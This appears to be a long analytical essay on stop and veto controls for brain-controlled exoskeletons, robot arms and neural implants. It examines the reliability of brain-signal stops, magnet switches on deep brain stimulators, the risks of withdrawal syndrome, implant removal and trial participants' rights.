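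Hold-to-run suits short actions such as raising a cup, but few people could hold a switch for an hour. It is also a poor choice for a leg exoskeleton if letting go makes the wearer sink towards the floor.

### A caregiver's switch

A caregiver can notice a problem that the user cannot feel or report. But a switch on the robot's head is hard to reach quickly, and it moves with the robot, which also drove to the kitchen in the home study. A caregiver 5 metres away who walks at 1.5 metres per second needs more than three seconds to reach the switch, plus the time to notice the problem. A caregiver who carries a "keep running" handset can stop the robot without walking to it.

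The user also needs a way to ask a caregiver to use the stop control. A caregiver will miss a raised eyebrow or a prearranged eye movement if they are facing away, for example while washing up.

### Stops decoded from brain signals

Stopping the device directly with brain signals is an appealing option for people with very little movement, and several systems allow it to some extent.

Mitra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, tested whether people could use brain signals to stop a moving exoskeleton. Eight healthy adults wore an electrode cap and had their right arm strapped into the device. They started a reach by imagining an arm movement, then tried to halt it near a target by imagining that they were stopping. Over two sessions, 64.5% of the stop attempts worked. In 20% to 22% of attempts,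 the decoder produced no result within six seconds, and in 12% to 17% it classified the signal as an intention to continue. After a missed stop, the exoskeleton kept moving into a foam target.

If attempts were independent, three in a row would fail about 4% of the time, and the reach would be over long before the third had failed. The success rate may also be too high. Participants chose when to stop, and any stop signal within the time limit counted as a success, so one that came before the person wanted to stop would have counted too. A new correction for signal drift separated "stop" from "continue" much better when the researchers applied it to the recordings, but they have not yet tested it live. Even a successful stop switched off only the assistance, and the motors continued to support the arm.

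Electrodes inside the brain do much better. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025), a man could "click" by attempting to move a finger. When obstacles appeared in a driving simulator, he braked after an average of 290 milliseconds by attempting to move his right index finger and 338 by attempting to move his left. He braked for over 90% of the obstacles, and his specificity, a measure of how well he avoided unwanted clicks, was also above 90%. He was faster than most of the 20 people without paralysis who used a mouse. In a simpler task, however, his specificity was only 73%.

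The man, in California, also drove a real car on a test track in Michigan, but without the click brake. He controlled speed and steering by imagining thumb movements. The researchers limited the car to 4 miles per hour and had a safety driver sit inside to take over before a collision. On one of the two courses, he saw the car respond an average of 1.3 seconds after his command, enough time for it to travel 2.4 metres. The researchers were right to have a safety driver rather than rely on a brain signal as the only brake.

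### Detecting that something has gone wrong

Some systems monitor the brain for an error-related potential, a pattern of activity that appears when a person notices a mistake. This approach is attractive for users who cannot move because it requires no deliberate action. In Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026), Hemanth Manjunatha describes a system that detects this pattern with an electrode cap and then slows the robot, stops it or returns control to the operator. The university gives no accuracy figures. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) reports on a similar effort to detect when a person thinks an AI has misunderstood them.

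Other groups have measured how well such detection works. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, a decoder not trained on the user gave a random error a higher error score than a random correct movement 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports that a speech implant could recognise its own errors with up to 86% accuracy.

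These results are too weak for a stop that people have to rely on, and better decoding would not solve the main problem, which is that noticing a mistake is different from wanting to stop. A user may want to stop a correct movement because it hurts or because the doorbell has rung. A user who is looking away may not notice a dangerous movement. The signal also appears only after the mistake, when a robot arm may already be pressing on someone's chest.

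Idle-state detection instead lets the device move only while the decoder detects that the user is actively trying to control it, like a hold-to-run switch operated by brain activity. Mitra and colleagues point out that the feeling of the arm moving and interference from the robot can mask the brain rhythms the decoder needs. The device may then stop while the user is still concentrating, or keep moving after they have stopped concentrating.

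### An imagined password

People with a speech implant can also control it with a word they only imagine saying. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues used this to keep private thoughts from appearing as text, in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025). Their system suppressed all output until it detected the imagined keyword "chittychittybangbang", which people rarely think by accident. A woman with motor neurone disease completed 80 trials, half of them with the keyword, and the system responded correctly in 79 (98.75%). With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as 93%.

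The test used a keyword to unlock the system, so if the decoder misses the word, the device stays off and the user can try again. Using a keyword to stop a device is much riskier, because the device keeps acting on the body if the decoder misses the word. The woman also waited for a cue before thinking of the keyword, and a frightened person may not be able to imagine six syllables clearly.

A shorter word such as "stop" would be quicker but easier to trigger by accident. Kunz and colleagues found that hearing or silently reading a word produces activity similar to that of imagining it, so a detector for "stop" might react when the user reads a road sign or hears the word on television. In an assistive device, an imagined keyword is better used to permit each new movement.

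### GUARDIAN

*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) presents GUARDIAN, a program that checks brain commands before a robot carries them out. It checks one hundred times a second whether the decoder is uncertain, whether the signal is noisy and whether the decoded command keeps changing. It also checks whether the resulting plan makes sense, for example whether the object is within reach. If any check fails, the robot halts.

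The researchers tested GUARDIAN on recordings from nine people who had imagined four kinds of movement. The decoders identified the right movement 27% to 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GUARDIAN still achieved a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%. Kim's *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces* defines this as the share of trials in which it either halted a wrong command or let a right one through. To reach that rate, GUARDIAN halted 52% to 71% of all trials. With the worst decoder, a program that halted everything would score 73%, even though it would let no correct commands through.

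The noise results are harder to interpret. The abstract reports about 1.7 times as many correct interventions in simulated noise, but in the text the rate rises from 36.5% with a clean signal to 98.1% with a noisy one, which is 2.7 times as high. The 1.7 is probably the increase divided by the starting rate. The 36.5% is also hard to reconcile with the 94% to 97% in the main test. Relying on either figure would be unwise until a live trial settles the matter.

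GUARDIAN could still help prevent a robot from acting on a garbled signal. But its four commands are grasp, release, move and rotate, so the user has no command to stop the robot. If the decoder mistakes one command for another with high confidence and the plan looks reasonable, the robot carries out the wrong command.

### Missed stops and false stops

Every detector has a threshold. Lowering it catches more real requests but also produces more false stops. False stops add up quickly because the detector has to make a decision all the time, even when the user is content. If it decides once a second and is wrong 1% of the time, the number of false stops is

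3,600 decisions per hour × 0.01 = 36 per hour

Someone who uses the device for four hours a day would have about 1,000 false stops a week. If they needed to stop it once that week, only about one stop in 1,000 would be genuine. To limit false stops to one a week, the detector could be wrong only once in 100,000 decisions. None of the brain-signal studies above tested a detector long enough to establish an error rate that low.

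A common remedy is to require several detections in a row. If errors were independent, requiring two would reduce the 36 false stops an hour to about one every three hours. But it would add a second of delay, and a detector that catches 90% of requests each time would register a request twice in a row only 81% of the time. Errors also tend to persist, for example when an electrode is loose, so the real improvement would be smaller.

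The home study applied this kind of filtering to muscle signals. The software averaged its predictions and accepted a gesture only when at least 6 of the last 11 agreed. This filtering reduced the false positive rate from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left hand and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right. It also added a delay of 240 to 440 milliseconds, which is reasonable for steering but less acceptable for a stop command.

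Whether an imperfect detector helps depends on how often the device makes a mistake. BCI, Decoded (2026), in *When a brain interface should undo a command*, works this out for a system that reverses actions when it detects an error signal in the brain. The numbers resemble those from *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, in which epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains played a racing game. The detector caught about 75% of wrong actions and flagged 5% of correct ones. Let *p* be the share of actions that are wrong, *t* the share of wrong actions that the detector catches, and *f* the share of correct actions that it flags. Reversing the flagged actions reduces the number of errors only if

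*p* > *f* / (*t* + *f*)

With these numbers, the threshold is 6.25%. The detector reduces an error rate of 10% to 7%, but increases an error rate of 1% to 5.2%.

This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but they seldom are for a stop. If a missed stop does *k* times as much harm as a false one, the condition becomes *p* > *f* / (*kt* + *f*). For a robot arm near the face, *k* might be 20, and the detector would be worth having even if only 0.33% of movements were wrong. For someone standing in a leg exoskeleton, a false stop can cause a fall, so *k* is much closer to 1 and the detector needs to be far more accurate.

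### Can a brain signal be a physical exit?

A decoded brain signal cannot count as a physical exit, because the request has to pass through an amplifier, a decoder and a control program, as it would in the UCLA co-pilot. If the program froze, it would block even a clear signal. In principle, an analogue circuit could avoid software by opening a relay when one brain rhythm becomes strong enough, but such a crude detector would probably miss many requests and stop the device when the user had not asked it to.

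Very few people have only brain signals to work with, so a stop control that does not depend on them is usually possible. One of Kunz and colleagues' participants was paralysed, unable to speak and dependent on a ventilator, but he could still communicate with his eyes. The designer should look for any movement that can operate a switch before turning to brain signals. If there is none, a brain-signal stop is still worth providing, but the rest of the device has to be safe when that stop fails.

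*A second-generation non-invasive brain–computer interface (BCI) design for wheelchair control* (Tam, 2025) proposes layered controls for a wheelchair user who cannot press a button. The headset reads the direction of travel from blood oxygen in the brain, and head tilt confirms it. The chair halts if the headset slips. In an emergency, any voice command can shut the system down, even one it does not recognise. Tam's experiments tested only whether the brain signal reflects the direction of a hand movement, so nobody knows how well the stops would work. All the layers run through a controller. A user who cannot move or speak could use neither the head tilt nor the voice command.

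The proposal also discards any sensor that disagrees with the majority. This makes sense for steering, where one odd reading is probably wrong, but when the user wants to stop, it could discard the only sensor that has detected the request. Any single layer should be able to stop the device, even though the false stops from all the layers then add up.

A safer design for a person with no reliable movement assumes that every stop request will fail. Suppose a robot arm helps this person drink. A slipping clutch limits the force of each joint to a level that cannot injure the user. A hardware timer cuts motor power after five seconds unless a new start command arrives, so at 5 centimetres per second the arm can move no more than 25 centimetres at a time. The user can give the start command by imagining a keyword or looking deliberately at the cup, because if the system misses the command, the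 user only has to wait. If the power goes off, a spring draws the straw away from the mouth.

On top of these limits, the device can stop when the headset slips, the signal deteriorates or the decoder detects a stop request. A caregiver also sits facing the user, holding a wired stop button and watching for signs of distress. The button is a physical way to stop the device, but the caregiver may judge differently from the user when to press it. A user who relies on a caregiver to press the button should not be left alone with a device strong enough to hurt them.

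## Switching off and removing neural implants

A neural implant's electrodes, and often its battery, are inside the body, so the user cannot stop it by pulling out a cable or taking it off. The designer has to build in a way to stop it through the skin.

Implants that only record brain activity are easier to deal with, because cutting power to the robot arm or wheelchair they control is enough, even if the implant keeps recording. Neuralink and Synchron have given people with paralysis implants that read brain signals to control computers, and for this use the stop also belongs on the controlled equipment. A user who wants to stop the recording for privacy needs a separate control. An implant that also stimulates, for example to provide a sense of touch from a robot hand, needs its own stop.

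### Coils, plugs, magnets and apps

Some implants have no battery and draw their power from a coil that the user wears against the skin. The coil's magnetic field drives a current in a second coil under the skin, but the field weakens so quickly with distance that moving the outer coil a few centimetres away cuts off the implant's power. Taking the coil off therefore stops the stimulation, whatever the software is doing. A user who cannot lift a hand to their head could get the same result from a chin switch that disconnects the coil's cable.

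Many research implants connect to outside equipment through a plug fixed to the skull. If the stimulator is outside the body, unplugging it stops the current. But the plug requires a permanent opening in the skin, which can let in infection.

Most commercial stimulators have an internal battery, which can last for years. The user can't disconnect the battery and can only signal the implant by radio or with a magnet.

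Patients can use a magnet to stop a vagus nerve stimulator, which treats epilepsy through a nerve in the neck. The generator sits under the skin of the chest and, according to LivaNova's *VNS Therapy™ Magnet FAQs*, contains a reed switch, a small contact that responds to a magnetic field. Passing the magnet over the generator for a second or two triggers an extra dose of stimulation. Holding it there stops all stimulation, and the patient can tape it in place. A doctor can disable the extra dose but not the stop function. When the patient removes the magnet, the normal cycle restarts with a pause. However, removing it within 65 seconds may trigger an extra dose, even if the patient stopped the stimulation because it hurt.

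Holding a magnet over the generator is the best stop mechanism among the battery-powered devices covered here. Patients can also use it when a faulty generator stimulates painfully or continuously. It may still depend on the electronics, because the generator has to time how long the magnet is present to distinguish a brief pass from a hold. Testing the magnet with the electronics frozen would show whether it does.

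NeuroPace's RNS System sits in the skull and stimulates the brain when it detects activity that could lead to a seizure. NeuroPace's *RNS® System Patient Manual* (2025) describes a magnet that stops stimulation only while the patient holds it over the implant. The magnet is not an unconditional stop, because the doctor can turn this feature off. After that, only the doctor can stop stimulation, by changing the settings. Patients also normally do not feel the stimulation, so they may not know when they need to stop it.

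Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends pulses through electrodes deep in the brain, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. According to Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* (2025), patients turn off this current model with an app on a handset, which connects to the implant through a second device called a communicator. Both devices must be charged. The patient taps "off", confirms the choice in a pop-up, and may have to hold the communicator over the implant. The handset's physical buttons do not affect stimulation. If the app freezes, the patient has to restart the handset. The helpline is open only during office hours on weekdays.

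The Percept also has an adaptive mode for Parkinson's disease, in which software adjusts the stimulation in response to the patient's brain signals. The app has a button to pause this mode, but pausing leaves the stimulation running at settings the doctor has chosen. That is a sensible fallback if the adaptive software malfunctions, but a frightened patient could easily mistake "pause" for "stop".

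According to a 2009 manual in the FDA's files, patients with Medtronic's older Soletra and Kinetra implants held a magnet over the device for one or two seconds and then took it away. This switched the stimulation off if it was on, and on if it was off.

| Implant | How the user stops it | What the stop needs | When stimulation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coil-powered implant | Takes off the coil | A hand, or a switch in the cable | When the coil goes back on |
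| LivaNova vagus nerve stimulator | Holds a magnet over the chest | The magnet, correctly placed | When the magnet comes off |
| NeuroPace RNS System | Holds a magnet over the skull | The magnet, and a setting the doctor controls | When the magnet comes off |
| Medtronic Soletra or Kinetra | Holds a magnet briefly, then removes it | The magnet; on the Kinetra, also a setting the doctor controls | When someone switches it on again |
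| Medtronic Percept PC | Taps and confirms in an app | A charged handset and communicator, and a working app | When someone switches it on again |

### When deep brain stimulation suddenly stops

Medtronic warns Percept patients not to turn off their therapy before talking to their clinician. The company says turning it off can cause a serious medical emergency for some patients.

In Parkinson's disease, losing deep brain stimulation (DBS) makes movement worse. A few patients develop a much more dangerous condition, DBS withdrawal syndrome. They become rigid and almost unable to move, run a fever, and may become confused or unable to swallow their tablets. Heart rate and blood pressure can become unstable, and damaged muscle leaks an enzyme into the blood. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a guideline of the German Society of Neurology, reports that the syndrome begins within hours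 to days in people who have had DBS for a long time. Increasing their medication is not enough, but they recover when effective stimulation resumes. The guideline rates the evidence as weak because it consists of case reports and small series.

*Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 210 people with deep brain stimulation (DBS). The battery had shut down in 28 of them. Most of the 28 had only a temporary worsening of movement, but three needed intensive care. The researchers call severe withdrawal rare, at 1.4% of all patients, but that percentage includes 182 people whose batteries never shut down. Among the 28 whose batteries did, the share is 11%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 28%. The 11% figure is more relevant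 to designing an off switch because it describes what can follow when stimulation stops.

Some patients die after losing stimulation. *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome*, a case series and literature review, tabulates published cases of people who lost it after 4 to 10 years of treatment. Of the nine men in the table, six recovered, and all six had their stimulation restored. Two of them had devices that had been off, and they recovered once someone switched the devices on. The other three men died. Two had lost their stimulators to infection and never got new ones, and the third got a replacement late. Doctors tend to publish the worst cases, so the death rate among all withdrawal patients may be lower than one third. The cases suggest that restoring stimulation quickly matters, although the sickest patients may also have been the hardest to operate on.

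The danger of stopping stimulation varies with the condition. Medtronic warns that stopping it in dystonia can cause status dystonicus, a life-threatening bout of muscle contractions. In epilepsy, seizures may return more intensely than before the implant and may not stop by themselves. Symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder may also come back worse than before. In essential tremor, which makes the hands shake, losing stimulation is usually disabling rather than dangerous.

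### Magnets in a winter coat

An implant that any strong magnet can switch off will sometimes be switched off by accident. Magown and Brownstone (2016), in *A Canadian Winter Indirectly Inactivates a Deep Brain Stimulation System*, describe a 67-year-old man with essential tremor whose Soletra stimulator kept switching off when he went outdoors. His hands then shook so much that he needed help to turn it back on. He spent two months looking for the cause and at first blamed a neighbour's new electronic dog fence. He found it when his reading glasses stuck to the chest pocket of his winter coat, where two hidden magnets lay over the stimulator whenever he zipped the coat all the way up.

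In *Electromagnetic Environmental Influences on Implanted Deep Brain Stimulators* (2006), Blomstedt, Jabre and colleagues found that external electromagnetic fields had switched off the stimulators of 20 of 172 patients (12%). Most of these incidents involved theft detectors or airport security gates, and 16 of the 20 patients had an early model, the Itrel II. Two patients had so much trouble that surgeons replaced their Itrel II with a magnetically shielded Kinetra.

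Medtronic responded first by shielding the Kinetra and letting doctors disable its magnet control, giving those patients an electronic controller instead. The next generation, the Activa, had no reed switch, and Medtronic advertised that patients could walk through theft detectors and security gates "with peace of mind".

It is less clear how much this helped. Magown and Brownstone cite a study of children with dystonia in which 18.7% of Soletra and Kinetra stimulators switched off unexpectedly, compared with 3.4% of rechargeable Activas, but the study did not confirm that magnetic fields were the cause. Their own search of FDA's database of incident reports found no significant difference between the models after allowing for the years covered, but such reports are a poor basis for comparison because they don't show how many people had each model. Boston Scientific's *Using household appliances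 and tools* still warns that strong fields can turn off its DBS devices.

Removing the reed switch made the Percept less likely to stop by accident but harder for patients to stop deliberately, because they lost a control that needed no charge, phone or app.

### An easy stop that is not a dangerous one

The central design problem for implants is that making them easier to switch off also makes them switch off by accident more often. For some patients, an accidental stop can be worse than the unwanted stimulation the switch is meant to end.

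The danger depends mostly on how long an accidental stop lasts. In Blomstedt and colleagues' group, 12% of patients had an accidental stop. If all these stops had lasted as long as those caused by a dead battery, and 11% of the affected patients had developed severe withdrawal, about 1 patient in 80 would have needed intensive care. Withdrawal takes hours to days to develop, which leaves time to notice a stop and reverse it. If somebody reversed 19 out of 20 stops in time, the figure would drop to about 1 in 1,600. These estimates are rough because the percentages come from different groups of patients.

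A magnet that stops stimulation only while it is present therefore suits these patients better than one that toggles it. An accidental stop ends when the patient walks away from the theft detector or unzips the coat, and a patient who wants a longer stop can tape the magnet in place. After an accidental stop with a toggle, the implant stays off until someone notices. A patient who applies the magnet twice in panic may also turn the stimulation back on.

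The implant should also raise an alarm when it has been off for about a minute, by vibrating or by alerting a relative's phone. The alarm can rely on software, as long as a fault in the alarm cannot prevent the implant from being switched off. In the winter coat case, an alarm would have revealed the problem within minutes instead of after two months.

The stop should bypass software, for instance with a reed switch that opens near a magnet and cuts the supply to the implant's output. However, *Technical considerations of functional MRI in deep brain stimulation* (2026) notes that magnetic parts such as reed switches made older stimulators liable to malfunction or shift in an MRI scanner, and that newer components are mostly non-magnetic. A patient might reasonably prefer safe scans to a mechanical switch, in which case the maker could connect an iron-free magnetic sensor to the power stage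 through a simple fixed circuit that bypasses the processor.

A patient who would be in danger without any stimulation could have two stops. One would return the implant to a fixed level agreed in advance with the doctor, as pausing the Percept's adaptive mode does. The other would cut the stimulation completely. Disabling the full stop would prevent accidents but also leave the patient unable to end the stimulation. A better precaution is to make sure relatives and the local hospital know how to restart the implant. Switch design cannot settle who should have authority in harder cases, such as when stimulation changes the patient's wish to stop.

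### Taking the implant out

An implant can still pose risks after it is switched off. NeuroPace forbids diathermy, a deep-heating treatment, for anyone who still has its leads (the wires to the brain) in place. The leads can carry the energy into the brain and cause injury or death, even if the stimulator is off or has been removed.

Removing a neural implant completely takes another operation. NeuroPace reports infection after 7% of implantations and bleeding in the brain or under the skull in 4.7%. It warns that removal also carries risks of infection and bleeding but gives no rates for removal. The long-term safety of both removing leads and leaving unused ones in place is unknown. Surgeons sometimes leave part of a vagus nerve stimulator's lead behind because pulling it off could damage the nerve. Complete removal may therefore be unsafe for some patients who ask for it.

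Research on removal mostly concerns people who had little choice. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on explantation, the surgical removal of an implant. Medical complications were a reason for removal in 83 of them. The most common was infection, with reported rates from 1.6% to 46.7%. Only 12 publications mentioned the patient's autonomy. In 44, "explantation" could also cover repairs, battery changes or reimplantation. The literature therefore gives little idea of how many people wanted their implant removed, or how many of them succeeded in having it removed.

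### Leaving a trial

Many people with the newest implants are in clinical trials. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (2026) says that participants must be free to withdraw at any time without reprisal, and may then request or refuse removal of the implant. Researchers should tell them beforehand what removal may cost and what happens if the company goes bankrupt.

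*The ethics of explantation* (2021) discusses a group of clinicians and ethicists who accept that participants arguably have a right to refuse to keep a device in their bodies, but who argue that researchers should not have to pay for removal if that would make the research unsustainable. The article objects, convincingly, that this puts a project's finances ahead of participants' basic rights. A sponsor can estimate the cost of removal before the first operation and set the money aside where creditors cannot reach it. A sponsor that can't afford this doesn't have enough money to run the trial. Without the money, participants who withdraw may only be able to have the implant switched off and left in place, even if they were told about the cost of removal beforehand.

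*To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* (2025), a study of Dutch research ethics committees, found that they seldom discussed removal. In one DBS trial, the researchers replied that removal was possible but that switching off would be more convenient. In the two BCI studies, however, the discussion covered both safe removal and letting participants decide whether to keep using the device.

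*Publication of Study Exit Procedures in Clinical Trials of Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020) calls for trials to report more openly how many participants leave, why they leave, and what happens to their implants. Until sponsors publish this information, people considering a trial have to ask for it. *Asking questions that matter* suggests asking whether the implant can be removed or kept at the end of the study, and what the risks of each choice are. Participants should also ask who will pay and get the answer in writing.

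### Losing an implant one wants to keep

A sponsor can also take away a device the user depends on. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her of coming seizures so she could take medication in time. When the company behind it, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant against her wishes, even though she and her husband had offered to take out a second mortgage to buy it.

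Vooijs and colleagues describe a participant in a seizure-prediction trial, probably Leggett, who felt confused, disoriented and anxious after her implant was removed. The researchers who reported her case asked whether removing such a device might violate a person's right to mental integrity. One person's account cannot establish how common such reactions are, and Vooijs and colleagues point out that most studies of this kind did not thoroughly assess participants psychologically before implantation. But Leggett's implant only recorded brain activity and warned her of seizures, so people can evidently come to depend on a device that never stimulates the brain.

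*Consent in flux* (2026) proposes treating withdrawal from a study and removal of the implant as separate decisions. If the device has become part of how a participant experiences their own body, the default would be to leave it in unless it posed a serious and unmanageable health risk. This default would have strengthened Leggett's position. But it should bind only the sponsor, and a participant who asks for removal should not have to show that they haven't grown attached to the device.

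Patients who are allowed to keep an implant also need someone to maintain it. Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision. A camera and a coil mounted on glasses supplied the picture and the power, so users could easily stop the implant by taking off the glasses. But in 2020 the company nearly collapsed and stopped supporting the device, leaving hundreds of users without repairs. When the external equipment broke, the implant stopped working too.

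### Putting the code in escrow

*Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics*, an essay MIT published in May 2026, uses the case of Second Sight to argue for a "Neuro-Escrow Standard". It is a policy proposal, not a study, and opens with an invented scene in which a paralysed man's robotic arms lock in a café because a licence server is down.

The proposed standard would require basic functions such as walking, grasping and speaking to run entirely on the device, with the cloud reserved for improvements and new skills. It would also require companies seeking FDA approval for high-risk neural interfaces to deposit their source code, model weights and compiler keys with a public trust. If a company went bankrupt, shut down its servers or ended support, the deposit would enter the public domain, and volunteers could maintain the software.

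Running basic functions on the device would prevent the failure in the café and protect users from network failures, expired subscriptions and closed servers. This is worth requiring whatever happens to the rest of the proposal. However, it would not give users a way to stop the device, because an exoskeleton can hold someone's arm just as firmly whether its software runs on the device or in the cloud.

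Escrow would help with software faults, but the Argus II users also needed spare parts, which volunteers cannot easily make. Someone would have to check any modified code before it stimulated a nerve, and clinics might refuse to install it without knowing who was liable for mistakes. The choice of triggers also matters, because Second Sight survived its crisis and merged with another company in 2022. A deposit that opened only on bankruptcy would have stayed closed, but the essay's wider trigger, the end of support, would have opened it.

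One objection is that published code would help attackers. The essay argues that secrecy did not protect the 465,000 pacemakers in which the FDA confirmed security weaknesses in 2017. It also cites OpenAPS, a volunteer-built insulin system whose algorithm was safe and effective in a 2022 trial. Both examples are relevant, but neither involves an abandoned brain implant. The pacemakers still had a manufacturer to issue a fix, and a person with diabetes can check their blood sugar and disconnect the pump. With an abandoned implant, attackers might find a weakness before any volunteer repairs it.

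The deposit would be more useful if it included circuit diagrams, spare parts, and money for maintenance and removal. It should also include the doctor's programming equipment and instructions for switching the implant off. Without that equipment and those instructions, a clinic might be unable to turn off an implant whose maker no longer exists. NeuroPace's current model can run for up to 12 years on one battery. If the doctor has disabled its magnet stop, only the programming equipment can end the stimulation without surgery.

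## Deciding who may stop, overrule or restart the device

When a doctor disables the magnet stop on a NeuroPace implant, the patient can no longer stop the stimulation, but the doctor still can. For every device that acts on the body, someone decides who can stop it, even if only by choosing who gets the password. This decision matters because the person who wants to stop may disagree with a carer, a doctor, an employer or the maker.

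### The case for a veto

Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017) proposed in the *Science* policy article *Help, hope, and hype* that any semi-autonomous system should include a veto that lets the user override it. In their example, the user triggers the veto by deliberately moving their eyes.

Their argument concerns who is responsible when a robot takes commands directly from a brain. It is hard to tell who caused a movement, partly because most brain processes are unconscious. A veto gives the user a clear chance to intervene, but a user who fails to use it could be liable, like a driver who fails to brake. Someone who picks up a baby with a robot they cannot fully control might also be negligent, even if they could do nothing once it went wrong. Manufacturers would still be responsible for the design and for warning users about the risks.

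It is fair to blame the user only if the veto works. In the trial by Mitra and colleagues, more than a third of attempts to stop an exoskeleton with a brain signal failed. Clausen and colleagues accept that safe and legal use depends on the veto's reliability. They suggest the device could record all relevant data, so that a court can tell a malfunction from misuse. But they warn that this would invade users' privacy and arguably discriminate against them, since nobody collects such data about other people. For a stop control, it would be enough to record when the user pressed it and when the power went off, without any brain data.

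Responsibility mostly concerns harm to other people. A wearer may also want to stop a device that is working properly and endangers nobody. The case for letting them do so rests on bodily integrity, a person's right to decide what happens to their own body:

1. A competent adult may refuse to let others move or stimulate their body, and may withdraw permission at any time.
2. A device that moves or stimulates the wearer does something that would need the wearer's permission if a person did it.
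3. Withdrawing permission achieves nothing if the device carries on.
4. If a stop needs someone else's agreement, that person may refuse, be absent or take too long.

The wearer therefore needs a stop that works without anyone's agreement.

The first premise has limits. A patient who changes their mind halfway through an operation has to wait while the surgeon closes the wound. Similarly, a leg exoskeleton can justifiably take four seconds to lower its wearer, because the delay prevents an injury. That reason would not justify a delay meant to give the wearer time to reconsider.

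Choosing to put on the device is a form of permission, which the wearer can withdraw. This answers the objection to the second premise that the device is simply the wearer's tool because they chose it. A harder case is a patient who asks a physiotherapist to make them finish their exercises, whatever they say later. The physiotherapist can remind them of this request and encourage them to go on, but an exoskeleton that kept moving their legs would be using force on someone who now objects.

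A brain stimulator can change a person's mood without moving their body, so bodily integrity does not cover everything at stake. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) support a right to cognitive liberty, which they treat mainly as a right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. They also propose rights to mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The right to mental integrity would protect people from interventions in their minds by others, including companies and governments.

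These rights extend the argument to devices that alter mood or thought, but a right to refuse coercion doesn't by itself require a switch. A state could claim to respect that right by letting people complain afterwards. The argument still needs the third premise to show that the user must be able to stop the device at the time.

The rights may also have exceptions. Ienca and Andorno point out that most human rights are relative, so a state may limit them where necessary and proportionate. If the right to stop brain stimulation is relative too, anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it in a process that the user can contest, and a default setting in the manufacturer's software does not meet that standard.

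### When stimulation changes the wish to stop

The argument so far assumes that the user's wish is their own, but a brain stimulator can change what a person wants.

In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Albert Leentjens and other Dutch doctors describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain stimulation (DBS) for three years. The stimulation relieved his movement problems but made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned but he was bedridden, and they found no setting that gave him both a clear mind and reasonable movement.

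The patient could leave the stimulation off and live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or keep it on and live on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself tolerably well. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent. He chose stimulation and was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, in accordance with his wishes.

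Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between too little and too much stimulation had narrowed as his disease progressed. Doctors who see this in another patient could discuss the choice before it becomes urgent. Such a severe dilemma is probably rare, but milder changes are more common. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that 4% of people stimulated in the same part of the brain develop hypomania, a milder form of mania.

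*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) discusses two philosophers' conflicting interpretations of the man's choice. Walter Glannon sees a paradox, because the man used his autonomy to choose a treatment that would take it away. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more like himself with the stimulation on. Richter objects that this is speculation without the patient's testimony.

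Asking him with the stimulation off was sensible because that was when he could think clearly, but it would be a poor general rule. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* points out that stimulation can also improve a person's ability to decide, for example by weakening compulsive desires or relieving pain. Doctors should ask when the patient can best understand and weigh the options, whether the device is on or off. If the patient gives the same answer in both states, there is no conflict to resolve.

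### Three rules and where they fail

The simplest rule is to follow the user's present wish. This works well when the user wants to stop, because stopping removes the stimulation that may have caused the wish, and the user can restart if they then feel differently. A user who wants to continue gets no such chance to reconsider, because the stimulation that may have caused the wish stays on. Under this rule, the Dutch doctors could have turned down the stimulation to ask the man what he wanted only if he had agreed while manic. The rule can also fail after a stop if withdrawal leaves the user too ill to reconsider.

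Another possibility is to follow instructions the user gave earlier. Richter thinks these could help when a person can no longer decide, as in an untreatable manic state. The Dutch patient in effect gave such an instruction, since his choice committed him to stimulation that he could not competently review later.

But someone who writes instructions before surgery does not yet know what living with the implant is like. *Consent in flux* argues that this lack of experience can weaken the authority of earlier consent, especially once the device feels like part of the person. Richter considers a patient who asked in advance for removal if their personality changed drastically. After such a change, the patient treats everyone badly but wants to keep the implant. Richter thinks removing it would be too intrusive, despite the instruction. Leentjens and colleagues likewise judge such changes by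 whether patients experience them as disruptive or liberating.

An instruction to ignore a person's later requests to stop would be especially dangerous. The person could sign the instruction before feeling the stimulation, and then be unable to stop it if it became painful.

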